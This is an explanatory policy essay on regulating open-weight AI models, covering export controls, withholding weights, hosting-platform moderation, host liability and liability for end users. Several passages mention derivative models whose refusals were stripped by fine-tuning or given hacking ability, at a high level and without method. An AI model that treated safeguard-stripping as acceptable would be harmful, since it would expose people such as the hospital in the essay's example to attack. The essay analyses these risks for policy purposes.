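Governments have few ways of influencing this decision. The EU can require a provider to assess a model with systemic risk. In the United States, Forlini reported in July that a planned process for reviewing advanced models before release would be voluntary. The Commerce Department has acted against models once, but they were closed. It told Anthropic that the company needed an export licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check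 every user's nationality, so in June it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Within days, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under a licence that let any company download it, according to Lawfare. The Biden administration's planned export controls on weights would not have covered a release like this either, because they applied only to closed models, according to another article in Just Security. The government never enforced the controls, and the November chip rule formally repealed them.

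If a laboratory withholds its weights, legitimate contributors lose the whole model, including the parts that raise no concern. Mishcon de Reya lists work that needs local weights, such as analysing privileged documents that can't leave a firm's own systems, or research that others must be able to reproduce. Commercial services also refuse some security testing, even when the tester has written permission. Mishcon de Reya would prefer graded access with real accountability to a choice between unrestricted local models and a service that can reduce a model's abilities without notice.

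### Hosting platforms

The hosting company can delete the merged model, which makes it harder for casual users to find. When the company runs the model itself, it can also screen requests and ban customers. None of these measures stops people from sharing copies privately or uploading them elsewhere under another name.

Moderation also affects innocent contributors, because dangerous models are rare and hard to recognize. Suppose a site holds two million models, and people have deliberately stripped the safeguards from 5,000 of them. A scanner that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 4,500 stripped models and almost 20,000 others. Staff could check each flagged model before deleting it, but they would need a good way to test it. They would also have to decide what to do about safety researchers, who make stripped models to study them.

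Making hosts liable, as the White House considered doing for Chinese models, would have a much larger effect. Suppose a host earns $2 a year from storing a typical derivative, and each year one derivative in 100,000 leads to a claim for $1 million. The expected cost is $10 a year per model. A host that can't tell which model will lead to a claim would expect to lose money on each one, so it would do best to reject uploads from anyone who couldn't insure the host against claims. The accountancy firm might be able to provide that insurance, but the hobbyist and the volunteers would not. In Europe, the Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability for illegal material it doesn't know about.

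### Liability for the final user

Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whichever model the attacker used. Punishing the attacker places no burden on legitimate contributors, so of these measures, it harms open development the least. But punishment comes only after the damage, and only if the police find the attacker. Compensation is even less certain. If the attack does $10 million of damage, the chance of catching the attacker is 5%, and the attacker owns $50,000, the hospital would recover at most $2,500 on average.

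The hospital might therefore sue somebody richer. Mishcon de Reya writes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it publishes a frontier open-weight model that later enables a large attack. A court would probably ask whether the laboratory could have foreseen the attack, and whether the later changes make somebody else responsible. The laboratory could argue that the accountancy firm weakened the refusals. The firm could answer that the refusals were a poor safeguard if training on tax questions could remove them. The hobbyist added the hacking ability, but probably has no more money than the attacker.

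Liability works better for accidents than for attacks. If the accountancy firm's assistant gives a client bad advice, the client knows whom to sue. The firm can buy insurance, and it has good reason to test the model and install corrections. A rule that holds businesses responsible for the models they use need not discourage the hobbyist or the volunteers from publishing. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, takes roughly this approach. It applies to software, and to people who substantially modify a product before selling it, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.
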